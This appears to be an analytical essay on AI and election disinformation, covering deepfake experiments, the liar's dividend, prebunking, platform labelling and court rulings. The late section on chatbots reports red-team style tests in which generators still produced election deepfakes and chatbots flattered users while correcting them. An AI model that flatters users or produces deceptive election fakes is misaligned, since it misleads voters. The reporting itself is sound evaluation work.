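An attack ad isn't a rumour, because it reaches people for as long as somebody pays, whether or not anyone passes it on. In the branching model, an ad with a reproduction number of zero can still reach millions. The Talarico song's large audience therefore doesn't show that people spread it. At a hypothetical price of $20 per thousand online views, $100,000 would buy five million views.

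Sponsors also pay to reach an audience, which AI cannot supply. They spent an average of about $620,000 showing each of the 220 ads on the October list. If AI saved $50,000 on making each ad, the saving would equal only about 8% of that. So generative AI probably matters more to a candidate for county office, or to someone who wants twenty versions of an ad, than to the groups that bought most of the airtime in the Texas race.

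An ad also leaves little room for the doubt that rumours depend on. Talarico knew whom to blame and could answer at once, while nobody has identified who was behind the account that first sent out the Slovak clip. The sponsor's name may not help voters much, however. Viewers can tell from a name such as Citizens for Sanity that an ad is propaganda, but they can hardly tell whose. In Texas, outside groups spent $74 million between 28 September and 11 October, while Paxton's own campaign spent less than $1 million.

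One counterargument is that ads and memes supply the images and frames that later rumours use. Daepp and colleagues describe this as the aim of the Indian creators, who wanted to shape how people saw a candidate and so how they would interpret new evidence. The theory is reasonable, and the Sharpie rumour of 2020 fits it well, since months of talk about a rigged election had prepared people to see fraud in an ink stain. But Trump did that with words, so the example shows that campaigns can influence how people interpret later events, but not whether AI images do this any better than speeches.

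Memes may have some of the same effect without making any claim. Nobody can fact-check a picture of Modi as a holy man, for example. Tim Niven, who studies disinformation in Taiwan, told the researchers that only some of what he sees can be judged true or false, while "narrative is everywhere". Pictures like these might create a mood in which a later accusation feels plausible, or they might only entertain people who had already made up their minds, and a count of likes can't distinguish the two. The joke pictures of Trump rescuing pets from Springfield seem to have done only the second, after that rumour was well under way.

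There is somewhat better evidence that images get separated from their original context, as the AI pictures of Taylor Swift's fans did when Trump took them from a satirical post. A still from an ad that puts a candidate beside Hillary Clinton could likewise lose any disclaimer and circulate as a photograph. Nobody seems to have traced a 2026 rumour to such an ad, but few people were in a position to. The University of Washington's logs exclude personal attacks on candidates, the kind of rumour such an ad would be most likely to contribute to.

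The clearest case of AI helping to frame a real event comes from Taiwan, though no campaign publicly claimed responsibility. Shortly before the 2024 election, a government alert about a satellite passing overhead was mistranslated as a missile warning. According to Daepp and colleagues, many posts then repeated the same message, reworded by AI so that it didn't look copied. An Indian influencer told the researchers that people do this because fact-checkers notice when many accounts post identical captions. The posts were based on a real official mistake, much like the misprinted ballots in Florida, and AI only produced more versions of one interpretation of it.

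Television ads allow a fairly simple test of whether ads supply frames for rumours. Local stations broadcast to fixed areas, so neighbouring counties can see very different amounts of the same ad. A survey in such counties could ask whether people had heard particular false stories about the candidate and whether they believed them. If ads do supply frames, belief should be higher where the ad ran most, even in stories the ad never mentioned.

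## Experiments on belief in fakes and on the liar's dividend

Counts of ads, posts and views don't measure belief. To measure it, researchers randomly show people either a fake or the same story in another form, then ask both groups the same questions. Apart from random variation, any difference in the answers comes from the version they saw. But participants watch the fake because researchers ask them to, while most users of a real platform never come across it.

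### Do deepfakes fool more people than text does?

Barari, Lucas and Munger ran the best-known test in autumn 2020 and published it in 2025 as *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They worked with industry partners and a professional actor to fabricate a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic primaries. They then showed 5,724 Americans a Facebook-like news feed of real stories about the primaries. Some feeds also included the invented scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Others included an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra.

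The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 950 people, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups was about four percentage points. So the experiment rules out a large advantage for video, but not a small one. The deepfake also lowered opinions of Warren slightly, but not significantly more than the attack ad did.

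The same people then tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Those who knew most about politics did best, but even they got only about 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied widely between clips. Only 21% spotted a fake clip of Hillary Clinton making a mild point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Lucas concludes that people are less likely to believe a fake the more scandalous it is, which limits the damage. That is reassuring about invented confessions, but less so about dull falsehoods, such as a fake clip of a candidate giving the wrong date for a vote.

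Making the 2020 fakes required professional help. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, tested what an amateur could do. An undergraduate on the team used publicly available tools to fake damaging stories about two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. The team showed one fake story and two true ones to each of 443 people in Ireland and asked whether they remembered the events. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% "remembered" the fake event when they had only read about it, 14% when they had heard or watched a deepfake, and 25% when the student had used a paid service.

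The effects on voting intentions were much less consistent. Hedrih says that the paid deepfake of Harris cut people's desire to vote for him by 23% and the audio clip by 31%, though the team's summary gives the largest fall as 20%. The fakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. The 443 participants were divided between two stories and several formats, so each of these figures is based on few answers. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text.

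Dan (2025, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*) found a clearer advantage for video over text in a larger experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos that implied a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. Videos made with older editing techniques did as much harm as deepfakes. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, compared three ways of attributing the same false message to one politician: a deepfake, a cheap fake and a real video with a false context. People found the deepfake and the cheap fake hard to believe, yet both left them with a false impression, and the deepfake also made them think worse of the politician.

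These results suggest that seeing a politician on video can do more damage than reading about one, at least for some stories, and that whether AI made the video matters much less. This is closer to the sceptics' view than to the predictions of 2023. But the design favours the sceptics, because the researchers had already made a usable cheap fake, which a forger without suitable footage can't do.

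All these experiments seem to predate the video generators of 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the Warren test with newer ones. The full title of *DF26* (2026), a study of current video fakes, is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". If that is true, viewers can no longer rely on glitches to spot a fake, though an implausible story might still give it away. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with three written versions of the same material, one illustrated with AI images, and the video did not draw the strongest emotional responses. The study tested material for surveys on international relations, so its results concern whether video moves people, not whether they mistake a fake for real footage.

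AI-written text has improved too, so video will not necessarily pull ahead of it. In *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (Dolan, 2026), people rated AI-written answers as more authentic and more relevant than politicians' real ones. The 54 experts surveyed for *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) still considered video a greater threat than AI-written text, giving video deepfakes an average threat rating of 6.19, against 5.57 for text.

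### Harm without belief

PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Some American participants watched a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, with artificial audio that made her seem to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. Dutch participants watched a manipulated video of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat. The fakes lowered opinions of both politicians, even among viewers who did not believe them, but most of the effect disappeared within a week.

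The experiment suggests that, among the openly artificial ads of 2026, the one with the AI-made song and dress may have lowered some viewers' opinion of James Talarico even though they knew it was fake. A disclaimer would not necessarily prevent that. Because the effect faded quickly, a fake released months before an election should have little effect by polling day unless somebody keeps showing it, whereas one released in the last few days would still have an effect. The Slovak, New Hampshire and Irish fakes all appeared within three days of a vote.

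Corrections help. Dan found that a journalist's fact-check substantially reduced the harm from fake videos and sometimes eliminated it. Murphy and colleagues told participants afterwards which story was false, and a follow-up with 300 of them found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories. In both experiments everyone saw the correction, which seldom happens online.

### Why denying the truth might pay

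When Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend, they reasoned that as people learn how realistic deepfakes are, they become more willing to believe that a genuine recording is fake. The dividend should therefore grow with public awareness. It should also be largest for recordings because, unlike written accusations, they used to be hard to fake.

A short calculation shows why awareness matters. Suppose that voters think a fraction *p* of damaging recordings are fakes, that an innocent politician always denies a fake, and that a guilty one denies a genuine recording with probability *d*. After a denial, a voter who reasons carefully should put the chance of a fake at:

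P(fake, given a denial) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

If voters think that 1% of damaging recordings are fakes and that a fifth of guilty politicians lie, a denial raises their estimate of the chance that a recording is fake from 1% to about 5%. If they think 10% are fakes, a denial raises it to about 36%, but only to 12% if they also think that four in five guilty politicians would lie. Denials therefore work best while the public fears deepfakes and still expects most guilty politicians to admit the truth, and they become less effective as more guilty politicians use them.

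### Five experiments with false denials

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran the first experiments on the idea, reported in *The Liar's Dividend*. The five experiments took place between February 2021 and November 2022 and involved 15,287 American adults. The researchers used real scandals in which four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had each made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Participants read about one of the scandals or, in two of the experiments, watched a clip of the remark. They then read a response that the researchers had written in the politician's name, or saw no response.

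Two of these responses falsely dismissed the story. One aimed to create doubt by stressing how hard it is to know what is true these days. It drew on remarks such as that of the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, who answered an Amnesty International report with "You can forge anything these days". The other aimed to rally supporters by blaming political opponents for the story. It drew on examples such as Jim Fouts, an American mayor who in 2017 called recordings of his derogatory comments "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

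Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table gives the increase in support compared with no response, in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one. The November 2022 experiment repeated the one from February 2021.

| Scandal seen as | Experiment | Denial that creates doubt | Denial that rallies supporters |
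|---|---|---|---|
| Text | February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text | November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video | February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video | November 2022 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

For written scandals, false denials clearly helped the politician. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed the politician when there was no response, compared with 32% to 34% after a false denial. The rallying message raised support by 0.28 among fellow partisans and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party. This second gain typically moved people from strongly rejecting the politician to rejecting them less strongly, which would win few votes.

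Lying won slightly more support than apologising in an October 2021 experiment by Schiff and colleagues. They gave 2,996 people a written scandal followed by an apology, a plain denial or the denial that creates doubt. The denial that creates doubt produced 0.10 more support than the apology. The plain denial produced about 0.05 more than the apology, but neither that difference nor the gap between the two denials was statistically significant. Every group saw a response, so the experiment can't show whether apologising is better than saying nothing.

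The small gap between the denials makes the text results hard to interpret. A politician who says "I never said that" about a written report relies on the reader's trust, as politicians did long before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues point out that the dividend may be no larger today than it was for liars in the past. They also note that public suspicion may have made plain denials more effective too, and the experiment can't distinguish these two explanations.

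The video results fit Chesney and Citron's idea poorly, since the dividend was smallest for video, where deepfakes should have helped most. Part of the reason may be that the politician only called the story false in the text version, but claimed in the video version that somebody had made a deepfake, which is harder to believe. The one positive video result may reflect growing awareness of deepfakes, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. It may also reflect the timing, just after the 2022 midterms, when party feeling was strong.

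The difference between the two experiments may also be due to sample size. In February 2021, about 418 people saw each version of the video treatment, and an experiment with groups of that size would detect a true effect of 0.14 only about half the time. The later experiment had about 715 people in each group. The dividend for rallying supporters against a video could therefore have already existed in February 2021, so the two experiments don't show that it grew.

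Schiff and colleagues also tried to find out how the denials worked. Their last experiment asked participants directly whether the politician had made the remark. When the politician gave no response, 44% believed it, compared with about 35% after either false denial. Three earlier experiments, which used vaguer questions, found no such drop, so some people may have supported the politician without changing their minds about the facts. A fact-check that rejected the denial removed the gain in support, though that gain had been unusually small.

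### A later test with real video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that the earlier videos had failed because many participants already knew them. In early 2024 they showed people in Germany real clips of two little-known American state politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas and Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words in speeches. Each clip came with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake, both invented by the researchers, and rated the politician's ability to lead from 1 to 7.

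Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey 4.07 and 3.01. The gap is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage over an apology in the American text experiment. But the Germans had no party loyalty to either politician, and an apology for being drunk at work confirms a charge viewers might otherwise have doubted. The experiment had no group that saw no response, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the lie and how much from the confession.

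The sample was also small and unusual: 182 people, mostly students and two thirds women. Those who read the deepfake claim were more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video, but Grohmann and colleagues estimate that this explains only 0.20 of the 1.22 gap, or about a sixth. The rest may arise because a politician who fights back looks more like a leader than one who admits to drinking.

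People who had read Phelan's apology, which accepted the footage as genuine, still gave the video an average rating of 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated. The slurred speech may have looked to them like slowed-down footage, a familiar kind of cheap fake. With such clips, a liar can exploit doubts that viewers already have.

### What happened to real denials

The politicians in the experiments were mostly obscure or retired, and only one experiment included a fact-check that contradicted the denial. Outside experiments, rivals and journalists can dispute a denial for weeks. The best-known Indian case of such a denial began in April 2023, when an opponent released two recordings in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the finance minister of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party's leading family of amassing illicit wealth. Thiaga Rajan said the recordings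 were fabricated. Experts who examined them for the news site Rest of World judged the second authentic but could not reach a conclusion about the first. The chief minister publicly supported Thiaga Rajan but moved him out of the finance ministry within a month.

A Sudanese case provides a rarer kind of evidence, a record of how people reacted. On 16 July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol responded to a leaked recording of a private conversation by saying that opponents had made it with AI. He argued that even a dead person's voice was now easy to imitate, alluding to a rumour that the leader of one side in Sudan's civil war had died. The recording was genuine. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) coded 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement on X and found that 91.4% distrusted the statement and two (1.9%) accepted it. By comparison, 9.4% of 106 comments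 trusted an actual deepfake of Sudan's army chief in March 2024.

The most-liked comments under a post are not a representative sample of the public, and Mohamed warns against inferring beliefs from them. The reasons commenters gave are more informative. Over a third of the reasons Mohamed coded for the Ardol statement were that AI could not have produced the recording, which had inside jokes, local slang and voices talking over one another. That was a reasonable argument in 2023, but it weakens as generators improve. Other commenters cited Ardol's reputation, an argument that does not depend on what AI can do.

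Trump has used the tactic against images of an opponent's crowd as well as a video of his own White House. On 11 August 2024 he posted that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd that met her plane in Detroit four days earlier, although journalists had photographed and filmed thousands of people there. The post fits the experiments only loosely because he was not escaping a scandal, but like the rallying denial, it accused an opponent of cheating. In September 2025 he said that a video of someone throwing items out of the White House was AI, after his own team had indicated that it was real, according to an Associated Press report that Cakiroglu and colleagues cite. No published survey seems to show whether either claim convinced anyone beyond his supporters.

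Sometimes the public dismisses real footage as fake without a politician's prompting. During the 2026 Iran war, so many AI videos circulated that people took a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake, according to *Liar's dividend*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki that cites the New York Times. OnlySky's *AI ushers in the post-truth era of politics* recounts how Zohran Mamdani's campaign released a reel of him getting his lines wrong to settle a controversy about one of its ads. The reel was convincing because few people would think to fake the mistakes, but a determined sceptic could say that the campaign had generated those too.

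There is little evidence that denials persuade people beyond a politician's supporters, and strong reason to think that many supporters would disbelieve damaging footage without a denial. In the 2020 experiment, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed genuine footage in which Barack Obama hinted to the Russian president at a post-election deal. 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about Covid-19. Nobody had denied either clip. A denial may mainly give people who already disbelieve a clip something to repeat to others.

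But the record includes a false denial only when somebody proves the recording genuine. A politician whose false denial convinces everybody will appear, if anywhere, in a list of deepfake victims. This is most likely to happen with leaked audio from a single source, because there may be no second recording to check it against. Schiff and colleagues tested text and video but not audio alone, so the experiments don't cover the kind of evidence at issue in both Tamil Nadu and Sudan.

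### Do warnings make people doubt real material?

Surveys find widespread concern about AI fakes. *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* (Democracy Works, 2026) reports that 85% of American adults surveyed in March 2026 said AI-made content would spread false information about that year's midterms. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a survey across eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. The American respondents predicted only that AI would spread falsehoods, so they could be right even if very few people saw any.

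These surveys can't show how the fear affects trust. More than four fifths of people share it, so there are few unworried people to compare them with, and those few probably differ in other ways too. Experiments can create the comparison by warning some people and not others. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two such experiments. The warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve both real and manipulated videos, and no better at telling them apart.

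That kind of warning does more harm as fakes become rarer. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 political videos a person watches are deepfakes, and that a warning makes the viewer ten percentage points more likely to reject any video. The viewer then rejects one more fake and 99 more genuine videos. The warning would do more good than harm only if it helped people tell fakes from genuine videos, or if fakes were far more common than counts of whole feeds suggest.

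Other experiments show the same side effect without any formal warning. When Murphy and colleagues asked participants to pick out falsehoods, a third called a true story fake. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an experiment with a fake clip of Obama insulting Trump. People who saw only the deceptive part were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it than people whose version went on to reveal that it was fake, but they were much more likely to be unsure. By Allport and Postman's rule, that uncertainty helps rumours spread.

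However, the damage seems to be limited to the story being denied. In Schiff and colleagues' American experiments, one false denial did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. It did lower trust by 0.12 standard deviations compared with an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the press got the story right. Grohmann and colleagues found that a deepfake claim did not lower trust compared with an apology. Only 23% to 33% of people who saw no denial in the American experiments said they trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. People can also doubt a particular clip without thinking any worse of newspapers.

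Better teaching may avoid the problem. According to an article in The Conway Daily Sun, written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot deepfakes of politicians. In the 2020 experiment, people with more digital literacy also identified more clips correctly. Both results concern skill, which a blanket warning does not teach. The test for any such lesson is whether people who took it still believe genuine footage that hurts their own side.

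### Warning people about a rumour in advance

Prebunking warns people about a specific false story before they meet it and explains what is wrong with it. It suits elections because their rumours are predictable. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested whether AI could write the warnings in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (July 2026). The team, led from the California Institute of Technology, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and did its fieldwork around the 2024 presidential election.

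The survey company YouGov recruited 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024. The trial went as follows:

1. Participants rated their belief in several election rumours and their confidence in the vote count, each from 0 to 10.
2. Chance assigned each person a topic, either errors in voter rolls or non-citizens voting. About nine in ten then talked to a chatbot, and the rest read a short article.
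3. In the treatment group, the chatbot or article explained why the rumours on that topic were misleading. In the placebo group, it covered something neutral, such as making a plan to vote.
4. Everyone read two short, real articles that spread rumours on their topic, for example that thousands of non-citizens had voted in Nevada.
5. They rated their beliefs again at once. YouGov asked them all back between 11 and 15 November, after the result was known, and 4,385 took part.

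Belief in the assigned rumours started at about 4.7 in both groups. After the rumour articles, it rose by about 0.19 in the placebo group and fell by about 0.13 in the treatment group, a difference of 0.32. One to three weeks later the difference was 0.20, still statistically significant. Republicans had started about 4.5 points above Democrats, so the warning's initial effect was around a fourteenth the size of the partisan gap. The warning moved Republicans, Democrats and independents in the same direction.

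The warning also lowered belief in rumours on the topic it had not covered, by 0.48 immediately and 0.44 at the second interview, which was more than on the topic it had covered. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of wider resistance to election rumours. Participants may instead have guessed what the researchers hoped for and rated every rumour lower. The effect lasted for weeks, which is some evidence against that explanation, though the same company asked the questions both times. The warning may have had less effect on the topic it covered because participants had just read articles promoting those rumours.

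The warning had less effect on trust in the election itself. It raised confidence in the national count by 0.16 points, with the largest gain among Republicans, but after the vote the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Trump had won by then, and Republicans' confidence had shifted by about one point, roughly six times the warning's effect. The warning did not raise people's confidence that officials would correctly count their own ballot or their county's votes.

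Articles reduced belief in rumours about as well as the chatbot did. Only 624 people read one, so the trial could have missed a modest difference, but an election office with a small budget could reasonably start with a web page. The rumours were about lawsuits, audits and old registrations, not deepfakes, so the result can't be extended to fabricated recordings. The trial also included no questions about true reports of election errors, so it's unclear whether the voters who learned to doubt rumours would also have doubted the accurate news that Palm Beach County had misprinted Tim Walz's name.

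## What platforms and AI companies did, and how it worked

In February 2024, less than four weeks after New Hampshire voters received phone calls in a cloned Joe Biden voice, many AI companies and social networks promised to protect that year's elections from deceptive AI. They said they would make their generators harder to misuse, help people identify AI material and deal with the fakes they found. Outsiders have since tested some of these promises, mostly those about generators and chatbots, because anyone can type in a request and check the result. What a social network did with the posts it hosts is much harder to check.

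### The Munich accord

Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok announced a voluntary accord against election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, and twelve other companies, including X, also signed, according to PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the Biden call, was one of the signatories. The number of signatories later reached 27.

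The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) applies to "convincing" AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively change how candidates, election officials or other key figures look, sound or act, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote. It does not cover AI-written text or cheap fakes, although the signatories acknowledged that cheap fakes can serve the same purposes. An AI picture of an anonymous man stuffing a drop box with ballots arguably falls outside it too, because the picture shows no candidate or official and doesn't mislead anyone about how to vote. The companies had therefore made promises about invented words and deeds of politicians, which AI makes easier to fake, but hardly any about the fraud rumours that monitors logged most often.

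The companies committed only to "seeking" to find and deal with deceptive material, the two tasks that mattered most for social networks. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) noted that the commitments emphasised labelling such material rather than removing it, and attributed this to the industry's reluctance to police political speech. The commitments ran only "through 2024".

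The main audit, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), came a year later. The companies had three chances to report their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% of the companies he asked replied. The accord's website invited updates that September, and fewer than half posted one. The Brennan Center asked all 27 companies in December, and 12 answered. Six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. On average, a company's reports covered about two thirds of the eight commitments.

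The auditors rated each company on each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and kept each company's best rating from the three rounds. *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the auditors accepted the companies' claims without checking them. Nearly two thirds of the "not met" ratings in the individual rounds went to companies that had sent no report in that round. A company could therefore be marked "not met" on promises it had kept, or be rated well for a detailed letter when it had done little else. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but described no mechanism. The audit is good evidence that the companies reported poorly on their own work, but it can't show how many fakes they caught.

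Nobody seems to have followed up on the accord. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said in August 2026 that its website had apparently disappeared and that there had been no recent reporting on it (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). True Media, a signatory that offered a deepfake detector to the public, closed in January 2025.

### How a provenance label reaches the viewer

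Several commitments depended on provenance, meaning information about where a file came from. A generator can attach metadata to a picture, which is a record stored in the file and signed so that software can tell if anyone has altered it. The main industry standard for these records is C2PA. The generator can also put a watermark in the picture itself. Google's SynthID makes changes that people can't see but Google's software can detect. The simplest method is a visible mark in the corner. When somebody posts the file, the social network can look for these signals and show a notice. It can also ask users to declare AI material, or run software that tries to detect it.

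Each step can fail. Some generators add no mark. Many apps rebuild a picture when a user uploads it, which can delete the metadata. The network may not look for the signal, or may display the notice where few people see it. Detectors don't fill the gap, since the one used on the Canadian election posts missed more than a fifth of AI images in its test. Suppose that generators mark 70% of AI images, 60% of the marks survive uploading, the network reads 70% of those and shows a clear notice on 90% of the ones it reads:

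0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 26%

In this invented example, every step works at least 60% of the time, yet about three quarters of AI images end up without a label. The missing labels matter if viewers start to assume that unlabelled pictures are genuine. If 10 of every 1,000 pictures are AI-made, labelling only lowers the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made from 1% to 0.74%. Deceptive pictures probably go unlabelled more often than the average AI image, because the people who make them don't want a label.

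The cases already described suggest that labelling was patchy in practice. Of the platforms that hosted the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly, only YouTube is known to have labelled it, and the University of Washington team found no labels on the flagged candidate images it checked. Labels can also be easy to miss. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) notes that the Republican video of a fake James Talarico carried the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters at the bottom right.

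California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to put provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. But the law doesn't require that other companies' software be able to read this data, Norden told Hendrix, so one company's detector may not find it in an image made with another's generator. In October, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots weren't checking for the data.

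Labels that do reach viewers have a modest effect, and can make them doubt true content as well as false. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. Readers rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines as false. Labels on pictures may work differently, but the pattern resembles that of general warnings about deepfakes, which made people doubt genuine videos too.

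The label also shows only how a picture was made, whereas in most election rumours what matters is whether the picture is misleading. A real photograph passed off as showing a different event gets no AI label, yet such photographs are still the most common kind of misleading image that X's users correct. Harmless AI images, such as a joke picture of Donald Trump cuddling a duck, get the same label as a forged confession.

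### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes like those on X. Its February 2026 election plan covers notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, an Election Operations Center, and AI labels based on industry signals such as C2PA, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The article also reports that an Institute for Strategic Dialogue review of Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok found that the platforms had moved some election oversight from fact-checkers and safety staff to automated systems and users, and disclosed little about how the automated systems worked.

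Notes have one advantage over fact-checkers, which is that the raters who must agree on them usually disagree with each other. Their weakness at election time is speed. Among the posts on X that Chrysidis and colleagues studied, AI videos got their first note after about 11 hours. How much that matters depends on how fast a post uses up its audience. If half of a post's views come in the first *h* hours, half of the rest in the next *h* hours and so on, the share that has already happened by hour 11 is:

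1 − 0.5^(11/*h*)

The note arrives after 92% of the views if *h* is 3 hours, 72% if it is 6 hours and 47% if it is 12 hours. Readers may wait longer while raters vote on the note. The 2024 rumour about Kamala Harris's missing votes turned into an accusation of fraud within minutes of its first big post.

Professional fact-checkers aren't fast either, as the Slovak clip showed, but Facebook did mark that clip false afterwards. An American fake would now have to wait for users to agree on a note. The change also means Meta can't produce an American figure for 2026 comparable to Nick Clegg's figure for AI's share of fact-checked misinformation in 2024, which relied on the company's fact-checking programme.

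X gave up little by comparison, since it already relied on notes. EconoTimes reports that NewsGuard, in its tracker for the midterms, found 57% of confirmed appearances of false claims on X and traced 17 of the 32 claims back to it. X may be easier for researchers to search than a closed network, which would raise both numbers. X sometimes acts against a single damaging account, but AI images and other images had similar removal rates after Canada's election, which suggests that X wasn't looking for AI images in general.

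### What the courts did to state laws

Some American states tried to require by law what the accord had left voluntary. In September 2024 California passed one law that allowed lawsuits over deceptive election media and another that required large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Harris campaign ad with an imitation of her voice, sued on free speech grounds in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In October 2024 the federal judge John Mendez suspended most of the first law, finding that it restricted satire and other protected speech. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, ruling that the first violated the First Amendment and the second conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

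In a similar challenge in Minnesota, a federal judge refused in January 2025 to suspend the state's ban on election deepfakes. The judge ruled on procedural grounds, which left the free speech question open. District court rulings don't bind courts in other states, and many state laws remain in place.

The second California law mattered more for rumours than the first because its duty on platforms would also have covered anonymous accounts, whose owners a lawsuit can seldom identify before the vote. Candidates sign their ads, and disclosure laws made no clear difference to how much AI they used. California's later transparency law regulates the companies that make the generators and does not cover political posts.

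### Chatbots and election falsehoods

The most thorough recent tests come from the Brennan Center, which published its first results in August 2026. Abdiaziz Ahmed, one of its researchers, describes them in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026). The work ran from February to August and had three parts:

1. The team gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and non-citizens voting, in the manner of people who believe them. It drew on the profiles and posts of real election deniers, and questioned the answers repeatedly.
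2. It asked AI tools to make images, audio and video that would support the same claims.
3. It showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic.

In October the team repeated the image requests.

All six chatbots rejected every conspiracy theory, even under pressure. Norden had expected them to give in, since chatbots tend to flatter their users. They did flatter users, praising their patriotism, for example, but they still presented the facts. Norden thinks this may persuade suspicious people better than blunt contradiction. The chatbots were less reliable on details. A third of the answers had a factual error, a third had a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these faults. Anthropic's Claude correctly explained why one bribed worker couldn't rig an election, but wrongly said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.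 Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

Other teams found similar results. No model in ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark gave an ambiguous or hedged reply to 22% of them and Google's Gemini to 18%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also found that chatbots did surprisingly well. Some of the AI summaries that search engines put above their results failed NPR's test, and Microsoft stopped showing summaries for those queries after NPR reported the failures. Google's summaries appeared for all but three of the test questions, and users can't turn them off.

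This may be the most encouraging result in the record, because millions of people now ask chatbots such questions. But the Brennan tests used old claims that journalists and officials had debunked many times, so the chatbots had plenty of good material to draw on. Norden expected this to help in 2026, because new fraud stories mostly repeat old themes. That reasoning doesn't apply to a new accusation against a candidate.

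### The Talarico accusation of October 2026

Such an accusation appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, when a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused Talarico of sexual misconduct. The research company Graphika and others linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had used nearly the same story against Tim Walz in 2024. X suspended the account that posted it, but the video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. That is about eight times the known total for the Slovak clip.

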